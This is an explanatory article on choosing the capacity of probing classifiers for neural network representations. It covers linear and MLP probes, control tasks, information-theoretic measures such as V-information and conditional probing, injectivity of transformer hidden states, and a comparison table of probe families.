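# How much capacity a probe should have: accuracy against complexity in reading hidden representations

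## What a probe is and how its capacity can mislead

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at a given layer is the network's hidden state for that input, also called a representation or activation. A language model has a hidden state for every word, or fragment of a word, at every layer. Each hidden state commonly contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none is labeled as standing for, say, tense or plurality.

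Probing is a way to find out what those numbers hold. A researcher chooses a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, and trains a separate model, called a probe and usually small, to predict the property from the hidden states. The network stays unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, describes probes as among the most widely used tools in the field.

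A probe's score is hard to interpret because it depends on both the network and the probe. The probe's contribution depends on its capacity, which is the range of input-to-label rules it can learn given its form, size, regularization (penalties that keep its weights small) and training data.

### Linear and MLP probes

A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, with d coordinates, and W is a grid of weights with one row per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant from the vector b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Its boundary between any two labels is always flat, which means a straight line if the hidden state has two coordinates and a plane if it has three.

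An MLP probe (multilayer perceptron) with one hidden layer computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)). The weights W₁ turn the hidden state h into a set of intermediate values, the function g acts on each value separately, and W₂ turns the results into label scores. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives this formula, omitting the constants for brevity, and uses a g that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function lets the boundary between labels bend. Without it, W₂ and W₁ would multiply into a single matrix and the probe would be linear.

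For a hidden state of 1,000 numbers and the 45 part-of-speech tags that Hewitt and Liang used, a linear probe has 45,000 weights, while an MLP probe with their default of 1,000 hidden units has 1,045,000.

### One experiment, from sentences to a score

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in "What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector", tested sentence encoders, networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector, for ten properties, including the tense of the main verb. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books and labelled each one past or present using an automatic parser's tag for the main verb. They used 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each label. They put each target verb form in only one of the three sets, so that a classifier could not succeed by remembering that "walked" is past.

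Next they ran every sentence through an encoder, such as one trained to translate English into French, and kept the resulting vector. They froze the encoder's weights while the probe trained, so training could not change the vectors to suit the probe. Training a probe on such pairs of vectors and labels usually means adjusting its weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the probe gives to the correct label. The validation sentences are used to choose settings such as the number of hidden units. The result is the share of test sentences that the probe labels correctly.

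Probe accuracy needs to be compared with other figures. On the tense task, guessing scores 50%, and a simple classifier that uses only which words occur, with no encoder, reached 77.7%. A probe accuracy of 80% would be 30 points above guessing but only 2.3 points above that classifier. Conneau and colleagues also checked 200 sentences by hand and estimated that the parser's labels were correct 85.0% of the time.

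Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes the score as a function of the probe, the probe's labelled data, the network, and the network's training data. According to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP blog post accompanying Hewitt and Liang's paper, a good score supports the claim that the hidden states have features that predict the property, that a particular family of functions can extract after training in a particular way on a particular dataset, and that carry over to new examples better than some baseline does. This claim is much narrower than "the network has learned about tense".

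### Where the two kinds came from

Belinkov traces the approach to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. In 2016 three groups independently applied linear probes to deeper networks. Shi, Padhi and Knight classified the hidden states of a translation system to see how much syntax it had learned. In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) trained logistic regression, the two-label case of a linear probe, on 1,000 sentence vectors and tested it on 500. Their most demanding task was telling whether the word "school" named the doer of an action or its object. The probe scored 91.15% on Skip-Thought vectors, which preserve word order, and 47.98% on averaged word vectors, which do not.

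The third group, Alain and Bengio (2016), fitted linear probes to successive layers of image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared the probes to thermometers placed around a machine. They kept the probes linear for two reasons. First, training a linear classifier with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Second, the last layer of an image classifier is itself linear, so a linear probe measures how close an earlier layer's representation is to the format the last layer needs.

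In their results on ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the end of the last block. The layers cannot have added information about the image, because each computes its output only from what earlier layers supply. The error fell because the answer became easier to compute with a weighted sum, so such a probe measures how easily information can be extracted rather than how much is present.

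MLP probes spread over the next few years. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) used them in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* to test sentence vectors for basic properties of the sentence, with a method meant to work on any encoder. Conneau and colleagues gave the main argument for MLP probes, which was that a property might be present in nonlinear form. They made their training sets large so that classifiers with many parameters could find it. Hewitt and Liang report that by 2019 MLP probes were at least as popular as linear ones. Another defence was that the two kinds of probe tended to show similar trends, though Belinkov cautions that correcting the score for what the probe memorizes can reverse a ranking of networks.

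### How a score misleads

A probe with enough capacity can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that if the hidden state preserves the whole sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task that could be learned from the sentence. A Stanford NLP post compares this to training a network to recognize objects in a camera's pictures, which nobody would take to mean that the camera has learned to recognize objects. In the post's toy example, linguists sort the words of a language into classes Q, R and S, while the network sorts them into only two groups, M and N. If the hidden state also identifies the word, the probe can memorize which words are R and which are S, and its accuracy will hide the fact that the network doesn't distinguish these classes. Control tasks, which keep the inputs but assign the labels at random by a fixed rule, measure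 how accurate a probe can be through memorization alone.

Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the property may be absent or, as Barez and colleagues note, the probe may not be expressive enough to find it. Early papers tended to conclude that the property was absent. Adi and colleagues, in a passage that Belinkov quotes, hedged this conclusion by saying that a property no classifier could recover was not encoded, or at least not in a useful way.

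Changing a probe's capacity does not help when another cue in the sentences predicts the label. In 95.2% of Conneau and colleagues' test sentences for tense, the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore do very well by detecting whether the verbs are mostly past, even if nothing in the vector shows which verb is the main one. That rule is simple enough for even the most constrained linear probe. Ettinger and colleagues anticipated this problem and asked for sentences varied enough that no other cue would correlate with the label, but they conceded that crude word-order heuristics could plausibly have solved their own "school" task.

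### Exclusive-or: encoded, or computed by the probe?

A hidden state with two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, is enough to show how form matters. Each coordinate is either 1 or −1, and the label is "different" when they differ and "same" when they agree. This function is exclusive-or.

With two labels, a linear probe can be written as one number, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b, and it predicts "different" when that number is positive. Getting both "different" cases right requires w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which add up to 2b > 0. Getting both "same" cases right requires w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b < 0, which add up to 2b < 0. No b satisfies both, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. The rule h₁ + h₂ + 1 gets three right.

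An MLP probe with four hidden units can get all four right. W₁ produces h₁ − h₂, h₂ − h₁, h₁ + h₂ and −h₁ − h₂, and g sets the negative values to zero. W₂ then adds the first two results to get the score for "different", and the last two to get the score for "same".

| h₁ | h₂ | Label | Linear rule h₁ + h₂ + 1 | MLP score, "different" | MLP score, "same" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | same | 3 (wrong) | 0 | 2 |
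| 1 | −1 | different | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | different | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | same | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Softmax turns scores of 2 and 0 into a probability of about 88% for the right label, and larger weights push it closer to 100%. The linear probe in practice does even worse than its ceiling. When the four cases are equally common, cross-entropy is lowest with every weight at zero, so ordinary training ends with a probe that gives each label 50%. A researcher who ran only that probe would report that the hidden state contains nothing about the label, although the two coordinates fix it completely. (Limits of this sort are an old subject: Minsky and Papert analysed in 1969 which functions particular network designs could represent.)

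Suppose h₁ is 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural, h₂ is 1 when the verb is plural, and the property is whether the two disagree, as in "the dogs barks". The MLP probe scores 100%. One reading is that the network encoded disagreement, because the two numbers contain everything needed to compute it, and the network's later layers are also nonlinear and could extract the label as the probe did. Another is that the network recorded two facts about the sentence but never compared them, and the probe made the comparison. Barez and colleagues describe the same two readings, and on the second they would call the property computable from the hidden state but not encoded in it in any meaningful sense. The hidden states, the probe's weights and the accuracy are identical under both readings, so the accuracy can't determine which is right.

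A linear probe, too, can compute a property that the network doesn't store. The linear rule in the table fails at exclusive-or, but it perfectly detects whether at least one of the two words is plural. If a network stored only the number of the subject and the number of the verb, the probe would still score 100% on this property, because it would compute the "at least one" itself.

The same doubt applies to real results. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for dependency edges, which show the word each word attaches to in the syntax tree. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of vectors, scored 89.0%, and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. They interpret the higher accuracy of MLPs on this task as a sign that some information about the tree is not available to a bilinear function. But we would also expect such a gap if the MLP had itself learned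 to infer some attachments from the identities of the words.

Hewitt and Liang's analysis of individual errors gives some support to the second possibility. On part-of-speech tagging, the two kinds of probe had nearly the same accuracy, 97.2% for linear and 97.3% for the MLP, but made different errors. The MLP was better at separating adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". It also kept tagging "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected a plural-looking ending and a proper name separately, then combined them. This hypothesis comes from inspecting confusion tables by hand, but if it is right, the distinction came from the probe.

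### Three meanings of complexity

Writers on probing use "complexity" for different quantities, and arguments can slide from one to another.

The capacity of a probe family is the range of rules it could learn. The MLP family above can learn exclusive-or, which is beyond the linear family. A linear probe can still have high capacity if the hidden state is long. With d coordinates and a constant, it can fit any assignment of two labels to d + 1 points, barring special arrangements of the points. Ettinger and colleagues' Skip-Thought vectors had 2,400 coordinates and their training set had 1,000 sentences, so an unregularized linear probe could in principle have fitted any labelling of those sentences. In such a case, only the held-out accuracy is informative. Alain and Bengio faced the same problem at a larger scale in Inception v3, an image network whose first layers have a few million features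 each. They fitted their probes on those layers to a fixed random subset of the features, partly to save memory and partly because a probe able to fit random labels would make the measurement meaningless.

The complexity of a trained probe is the complexity of the rule it learned. A probe with a million weights may still learn something close to a weighted sum. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its part-of-speech accuracy went from 97.3% to 97.2%, so a far simpler rule than the larger family permits was enough for the task. This does not show how simple the 1,000-unit probe's own rule was, which has to be measured on the trained probe itself, for instance by the number of bits it takes to describe it.

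The amount of training data a researcher supplies helps set a probe's capacity, but the amount the probe needs to reach a given accuracy is a finding about how the hidden states encode the property. One probe family may need a few hundred sentences at one layer and tens of thousands at another. Hewitt and Liang cut their training set from 39,832 sentences to 4,000 and then to 400. For part of speech, training on fewer sentences made the probe less able to memorize arbitrary labels, with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. For dependency edges, accuracy dropped significantly.

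## Deciding what the probe result is meant to show

Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe scored higher than their bilinear probe on dependency edges. Which score is the better measurement depends on what a researcher wants to claim. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, draw on neuroscience, where researchers decoded brain activity years before anyone probed a language model. They argue that a study's goal should determine the probe's capacity. Four claims matter most: that the property is present in the hidden states, that it is easy to extract, that the network uses it, and that the probe works as a detector.

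### Four claims and the capacity each one needs

A property is present if some function, however complicated, could compute it from the hidden states. Any limit on the probe might exclude that function, so a test of presence needs the strongest probe that the training data can support. If that probe succeeds, we learn little about what the network has done. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Stanford NLP's version of the comparison uses a camera instead of a retina.

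Whether a property is easy to extract depends on the tools allowed, which a researcher specifies by limiting the probe. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for choosing those limits. A researcher may want to know whether the next stage of the network could readily extract the property. The probe should then imitate that stage, and it may have to be nonlinear, because most steps between layers are nonlinear. Alternatively, a researcher may be looking for simple structure, such as classes that a flat boundary separates. The probe's form is then the hypothesis being tested, and success is more interesting when that form is simpler.

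Showing that the network uses a property requires an intervention, which changes the hidden state and measures the effect on the output. Probe accuracy isn't enough, whatever the probe's capacity. A probe can locate the pattern to change, and Ivanova and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer one capacity for this. They mention speculation that simpler probes are more likely to find patterns that causally affect the output, but nobody had shown this systematically when they wrote.

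A detector only has to be right about new inputs. Ivanova and colleagues give predicting clinical disorders from brain data as an example of pure prediction, and a correct prediction there is useful however the brain encodes the disorder. If an MLP probe makes fewer errors than a linear one on the inputs it will be used on, and doesn't take too much compute to run, it is the better detector, even if it learned much of the task itself. The main danger is that the probe relies on a spurious correlation that no longer holds after deployment.

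### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the first of these claims as the purpose of probing and gave it a mathematical form. Let T be the label and R the hidden state. The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the hidden state. Eight equally common tags have an entropy of 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is available. The difference between them is the mutual information:

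I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Nobody can compute H(T|R) directly, because it depends on the true probability p of each label given each hidden state. A trained probe supplies its own probabilities, q, and a researcher can measure their cross-entropy in bits, written H_q(T|R). The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits that the probe's imperfect probabilities cost. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, and therefore:

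I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

The gap between the two sides is exactly the KL divergence, so a better probe gives a tighter bound.

Suppose that H(T) is 3.0 bits, and that a linear probe has a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits and an MLP probe 0.4. From the linear probe, we can conclude that the hidden states contain at least 2.4 bits about the label, and from the MLP, at least 2.6. Both conclusions are true, but the MLP's estimate is closer to the real value. If the true remaining uncertainty were 0.3 bits, the information would be 2.7 bits, and the estimates would be too low by 0.3 and 0.1. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks with different settings and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. Cross-entropy, like accuracy, has to be measured on held-out data.

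The exclusive-or example shows how loose a bound can be. The hidden state determines the label, so the mutual information equals the label's entropy, 1 bit. The trained linear probe does no better than chance. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit, so its bound is zero, which is valid but uninformative. The MLP probe has a cross-entropy of 0.18 bits and a bound of 0.82 bits, and larger weights bring the bound close to 1 bit.

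On this view, a probe can learn the task from hidden states only if they contain information about the property, which is all that mutual information measures. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the hidden states encode the property or the probe has learned the task, but both can be true.

### What follows if every input has its own hidden state

Pimentel and colleagues then derived a result that undermines the question of whether information is present in a representation. Under the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, computing a function of some data can't add information about anything else. The hidden states R are a function of the sentence S, so I(T;R) can't exceed I(T;S). If no two sentences have the same hidden states, the sentence is also a function of its hidden states, so I(T;S) can't exceed I(T;R). The two quantities are then equal, which means BERT's hidden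 states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence does.

The proof depends only on the hidden states being distinct, so it applies equally to an untrained network that meets this condition. It also covers properties that seem to depend on what a network has learned, such as whether a statement is true. Given how the world is, the words "Paris is the capital of France" determine whether the statement is true. By this measure, the sentence already contains its truth value and so do the untrained network's hidden states, so training can't increase the amount measured.

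In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences have different vectors. They argued that sentences are countable while the possible vectors form a continuum, so two sentences would be vanishingly unlikely to share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design common in text generators. They showed that, for prompts up to any fixed length, the map from a prompt to the hidden state of its last token is injective with probability one over the random starting weights, meaning that no two prompts share a state.

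The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing, for any pair of prompts, weights that give them different hidden states. Randomly initialized weights therefore fall outside the zero set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into it. The theorem thus covers both untrained and trained networks, but not BERT, whose attention is bidirectional.

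Experiments on real models are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, defined as distances below 0.000001. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with the hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only if the inputs are restricted to real ones, because parts of a transformer, such as normalization, map different vectors to the same result.

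Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered the prompts. Their algorithm uses the hidden states at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, running the network on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Unlike a probe, the algorithm needs the network itself to check each guess. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

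Nikolaou and colleagues infer that when a probe fails, missing information is not the reason. This follows for the last token of a prompt but not for every hidden state, because in a left-to-right model the state at a given word depends only on the text up to that word. Pimentel and colleagues give the example of "love is blind", where only the context shows that "love" is a noun. A left-to-right model has the same hidden state for an opening "love" whatever comes next, so that state can't show whether the word is a noun. For states like this, it is still worth testing whether the information is present. For states that cover the whole input, a strong probe's success confirms what the theory already implies. According to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), the open question is how the recoverable signal relates to the directions that the model uses for prediction.

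### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues looked for a more informative quantity in how much a hidden state adds to something simpler. A control function c turns the hidden state into a poorer representation. Theirs recovers the identity of the word and replaces it with a static word vector, such as one produced by the tool fastText. The gain is the information lost in the process:

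G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

They trained one probe on multilingual BERT's hidden states and another on static fastText vectors, then subtracted the first probe's cross-entropy from the second's. They did this for eleven languages. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. Only five of the eleven languages had a positive gain, and the largest was 8.8%, in Korean.

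The estimated gain for Turkish was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because the control vector is computed from the hidden state, so the BERT probe must have fallen further short of the ideal than the fastText probe did. Each cross-entropy gives a valid bound, but the difference between them doesn't bound the gain and can be too high or too low.

For dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and the word it attaches to, the gain was positive in all eleven languages. It was largest in English, at 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues considered this modest, but the percentage is small partly because most labels can be predicted from the words alone. The English cross-entropy fell from 1.00 bits with fastText's static vectors to 0.45 with BERT's hidden states, so the hidden states removed more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

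Even a perfectly estimated gain would be the same for every network with distinct hidden states. It would equal the information that the sentence adds to the word, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this. They recommended that future work define ease of extraction, but did not attempt to do so themselves.

Estimating mutual information without a classifier has the same problem. Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, estimated how much BERT's hidden states reveal about whole graphs of a sentence's syntax or meaning, and found that they reveal more about syntax. Their estimate also comes from a small neural network, trained to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information. If each sentence determines both graphs, and different sentences have different hidden states, then the hidden states contain all the information about both graphs. The difference they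 found would then reflect what their estimator could extract.

### A rich representation or a capable probe

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that Hewitt and Liang's distinction survives in Pimentel and colleagues' own equations. Rearranged, these give:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy of the labels is fixed, so a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information, meaning a rich representation, or from a low KL divergence, which Zhu and Rudzicz describe as the probe learning the task. A probe can therefore score better on a network whose hidden states contain less information about the labels. Suppose the labels again have 3.0 bits of entropy. If one network's hidden states contain 2.9 bits about them and the probe fails to extract 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.6 bits. If another network's hidden states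 contain only 2.6 bits and the probe extracts them all, the cross-entropy is 0.4 bits.

The equation shows that two quantities affect the score, but a low KL divergence can mean either that a large probe computed the property itself or that the network represented it so plainly that a small probe could extract it. If the network in the exclusive-or example also stored the product h₁h₂ as a third coordinate, a linear probe could bring the divergence as close to zero as the MLP does.

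When hidden states are distinct, the mutual information is the same for every network and layer that covers the whole input, so any difference in cross-entropy must come from the KL term. Pimentel and colleagues had treated this term as an estimation error, but it is the only part of the score that can show how the networks differ.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two remedies. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomize the labels, and the resulting measure is called selectivity. Control functions keep the labels and alter the hidden states. If researchers measure both in cross-entropy, the error in each is the KL divergence on the real task minus the KL divergence on the control, apart from terms that don't depend on the hidden states. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore call the methods equivalent.

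Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent, because each word is assigned one label and the hidden state usually identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues' fastText vectors also carry information about the real labels. The proof therefore covers fully randomized controls, not the ones either group used.

The experimental support is weak as well. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations for part of speech by selectivity and by gain. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because measuring the same control by accuracy and by cross-entropy gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, a probe's rank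 seems to depend heavily on the measure, so a researcher who reports only one measure should say why.

### Information that a restricted probe can use

Measuring how easily information can be extracted requires a definition of information that depends on who is extracting it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides one and uses encrypted messages as an example. An opponent's intercepted messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the code.

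Xu and colleagues' V-information replaces the ideal reader with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. Write f[r](t) for the probability that predictor f gives to label t when it receives hidden state r. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](t)

Here "inf", the infimum, means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. The usable information is the reduction from the best that the family can do without the hidden state, written ∅:

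I_V(R→T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|R)

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input. A linear probe can ignore its input by setting its weights to zero and keeping only the constant terms. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

The data-processing inequality does not hold for V-information. If V contains ordinary text classifiers, the encrypted messages have almost no V-information about the plans, and the decrypted text has much more. Decryption creates usable information even though the decrypted text is a function of the encrypted messages. The layers of a network can do the same, which is why Alain and Bengio's linear probes could improve from layer to layer without any new information about the image.

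V-information also changes the meaning of the earlier numbers. If the probes with cross-entropies of 0.6 and 0.4 bits are the best linear and MLP probes, then linear probes can use 2.4 bits and MLPs can use 2.6. These are exact values of two different quantities, whereas the mutual-information argument treated them as a worse and a better estimate of the same quantity. For exclusive-or, linear probes can use 0 bits and MLPs 1 bit. A researcher still needs the best available predictor in the chosen family, because a badly trained linear probe will understate how much information linear probes can use.

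A restricted family also has a statistical advantage. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of an estimate from N examples. The bound grows with the family's complexity and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. With few labelled examples, an estimate for a loosely constrained family of probes can be unreliable even if that family is the right one in principle.

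The definition treats V as given and leaves out how many examples a probe needs. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) addressed the second point in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. They called it unintuitive that hidden states should contain exactly the same information as the sentence, and traced this earlier result to the assumption that the true probabilities are known. They instead measure how much a learner with a stated prior gains from the hidden states after N labelled examples, which produces a curve over N. With unlimited data, the curve approaches the V-information of the learner's family, or the full mutual information if that family includes the true probabilities.

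With little data, the value can be negative. In the lowest-data conditions tested, a learner given BERT's long vectors overfitted and predicted labels less well than a simple model of how common each label is. Description length, which counts the bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe, is another way to account for how difficult the labels are to learn.

### Measuring what the baseline lacks

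Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) used V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues in *Conditional probing*. They accepted the proof about mutual information but concluded from it that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. A representation that assigned each sentence a unique arbitrary number would contain as much information as BERT's hidden states but would be much less useful.

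They also found a flaw in the usual baseline comparison, which subtracts the score of a probe on static word vectors from that of a probe on hidden states. Suppose that labels have 3.0 bits of entropy, the word alone provides 2.8 of them, and a hidden state stores only the other 0.2. The subtraction gives 0.2 − 2.8 = −2.6 bits, which suggests that the hidden state adds nothing, even though it contains exactly the information that the word vector lacks.

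In conditional probing, one probe receives the baseline vector B joined to the hidden state, and the other receives B joined to a vector of zeros. If the probe family can combine the two vectors, the difference between the two probes' scores is what the hidden state adds beyond the baseline, which in this example is 3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2 bits. Including B matters because a linear probe may not be able to recover the word from the hidden state. An unrestricted probe could recover it, so this step would be unnecessary.

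Hewitt and colleagues tested the method with linear probes on ELMo, which has a layer of static word vectors followed by two contextual layers. For part of speech, the usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first contextual layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from the second layer making the word itself harder to extract. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information missing from the static vectors also lasted into deeper layers than the usual subtraction suggested. The two methods gave the same trends for named entities and sentiment.

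### Matching the probe to the network's next component

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately did not say which family is correct, and described the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed taking the family from the network itself. To find out how much information a component could extract, a researcher gives the probe the same form as that component. This leads to a linear probe at the last layer, as Alain and Bengio had reasoned, but can lead to a quite different probe elsewhere.

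The probe has the same form and size as an attention head, the component of a transformer that combines information from different words. A head has two matrices, K and Q, and scores each pair of words i and j by the dot product of K·rᵢ and Q·rⱼ, where rᵢ is the representation of word i. A softmax turns the scores into weights. The probe's K and Q start from random values, and training adjusts them to make the product of the weights along the edges of the correct syntax tree large compared with the product for every other possible tree.

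Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits, or 90% of the total, from BERT's seventh layer. It extracted at most 27.7 bits from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, two related models, and far less from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. A probe with limited capacity can show this difference between the trained and untrained networks, but mutual information can't if the untrained network's hidden states are distinct.

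They also tried a more constrained probe, with K and Q forced to be equal, as a stand-in for earlier probes of syntax. It recovered at most 23 bits in English. A researcher who used only that probe would have underestimated by about 5 bits how much an attention head could extract.

The 28 bits are an upper limit on what one head reading that layer could use. Several later layers working in sequence might extract more, and the actual heads might use much less. When Pimentel and colleagues put BERT's own trained attention weights in place of the probe's, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees. Each head may use a different part of the tree, or BERT may make little use of the information in its attention weights. A probe with the right capacity can't show which explanation is correct.

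## Choosing a probe family

Pimentel and colleagues modeled their probe on the network's own attention heads. Most researchers instead choose from a few standard families. The table compares these families for a yes/no property and a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, the size in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta.

| Family | Score for "yes" | Numbers to set | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
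| Difference of class means | (m₁ − m₀)·h + b | 4,097, computed from averages | A shift that larger, unrelated variation swamps |
| Linear on k neurons | Weighted sum of k coordinates + b | k + 1, plus the choice of neurons | A property spread over many neurons |
| Low-rank linear | Same as linear for two labels | 4,097 | Many labels that need many directions |
| Linear | w·h + b | 4,097 | Exclusive-or |
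| Rank-1 quadratic | (u·h + a)(v·h + c) + w·h + b | 12,291 | Rules that need several products |
| Full quadratic | All squares and products of coordinates, plus w·h + b | 8,394,753 | Rules that need products of three or more coordinates |
| MLP, 256 hidden units | w₂·g(W₁h + b₁) + b | 1,049,089 | Rules that need more units or more data |
| Attention, one head | Weighted average of v·hⱼ over tokens j, + b | 8,193 | Rules that compare tokens with one another |

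Here m₁ and m₀ are the average hidden states of the "yes" and "no" examples, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The MLP has 4,096 × 256 weights and 256 constants in its first step, and 256 weights and one constant in its second.

### What each family can detect

A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from one class average to the other and puts its boundary midway between them. It has no learned weights or regularization, so *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses it to check whether hidden states separate true medical answers from false ones without a fitted classifier.

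A difference-of-means probe can miss properties that a trained linear probe finds. Suppose h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and n is an unrelated quantity that is 3 or −3 equally often. The class averages differ only in h₁, so the difference-of-means probe ignores h₂. Its output is 4 or −2 for "yes" and 2 or −4 for "no", so classifying by sign gets half the cases wrong. A trained linear probe can use h₁ − h₂, which equals y.

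Increasing weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, moves a linear probe toward the simpler difference-of-means probe. Under a very heavy penalty, the weights stay near zero and every predicted probability stays near 50%. Each "yes" example then moves the weights toward its hidden state, and each "no" example moves them away, all by about the same amount. If the classes are the same size, the weights end up pointing in the direction of the difference between the class means.

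Sparse probes use only k neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers. This is the tightest constraint that still gives a specific answer, because success with k = 1 identifies a neuron that a researcher can inspect. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing to examine whether "context neurons" each respond to only one thing, and to catalogue early-layer neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to several things predicts a property poorly by itself, but several such neurons together may predict it well. Increasing k until accuracy levels off therefore shows how widely the network spreads the property across neurons.

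Choosing the neurons adds capacity that isn't included in k + 1. If each of 4,096 neurons is positive on a random half of the inputs, then with ten training examples, about eight neurons will perfectly match the labels or their reverse by luck. With 100 examples, the chance of any such match is negligible.

A low-rank linear probe reduces the hidden state to a few weighted sums and computes every label's score from them. Limiting the rank makes no difference for a yes/no property, because an ordinary linear probe needs only one weighted sum. For 45 part-of-speech tags, a full linear probe has 184,320 weights and a rank-5 probe has 20,705, but the rank-5 probe works only if five weighted sums can distinguish the tags. Hewitt and Liang tested rank limits, along with dropout and weight decay, as ways to stop probes from memorizing.

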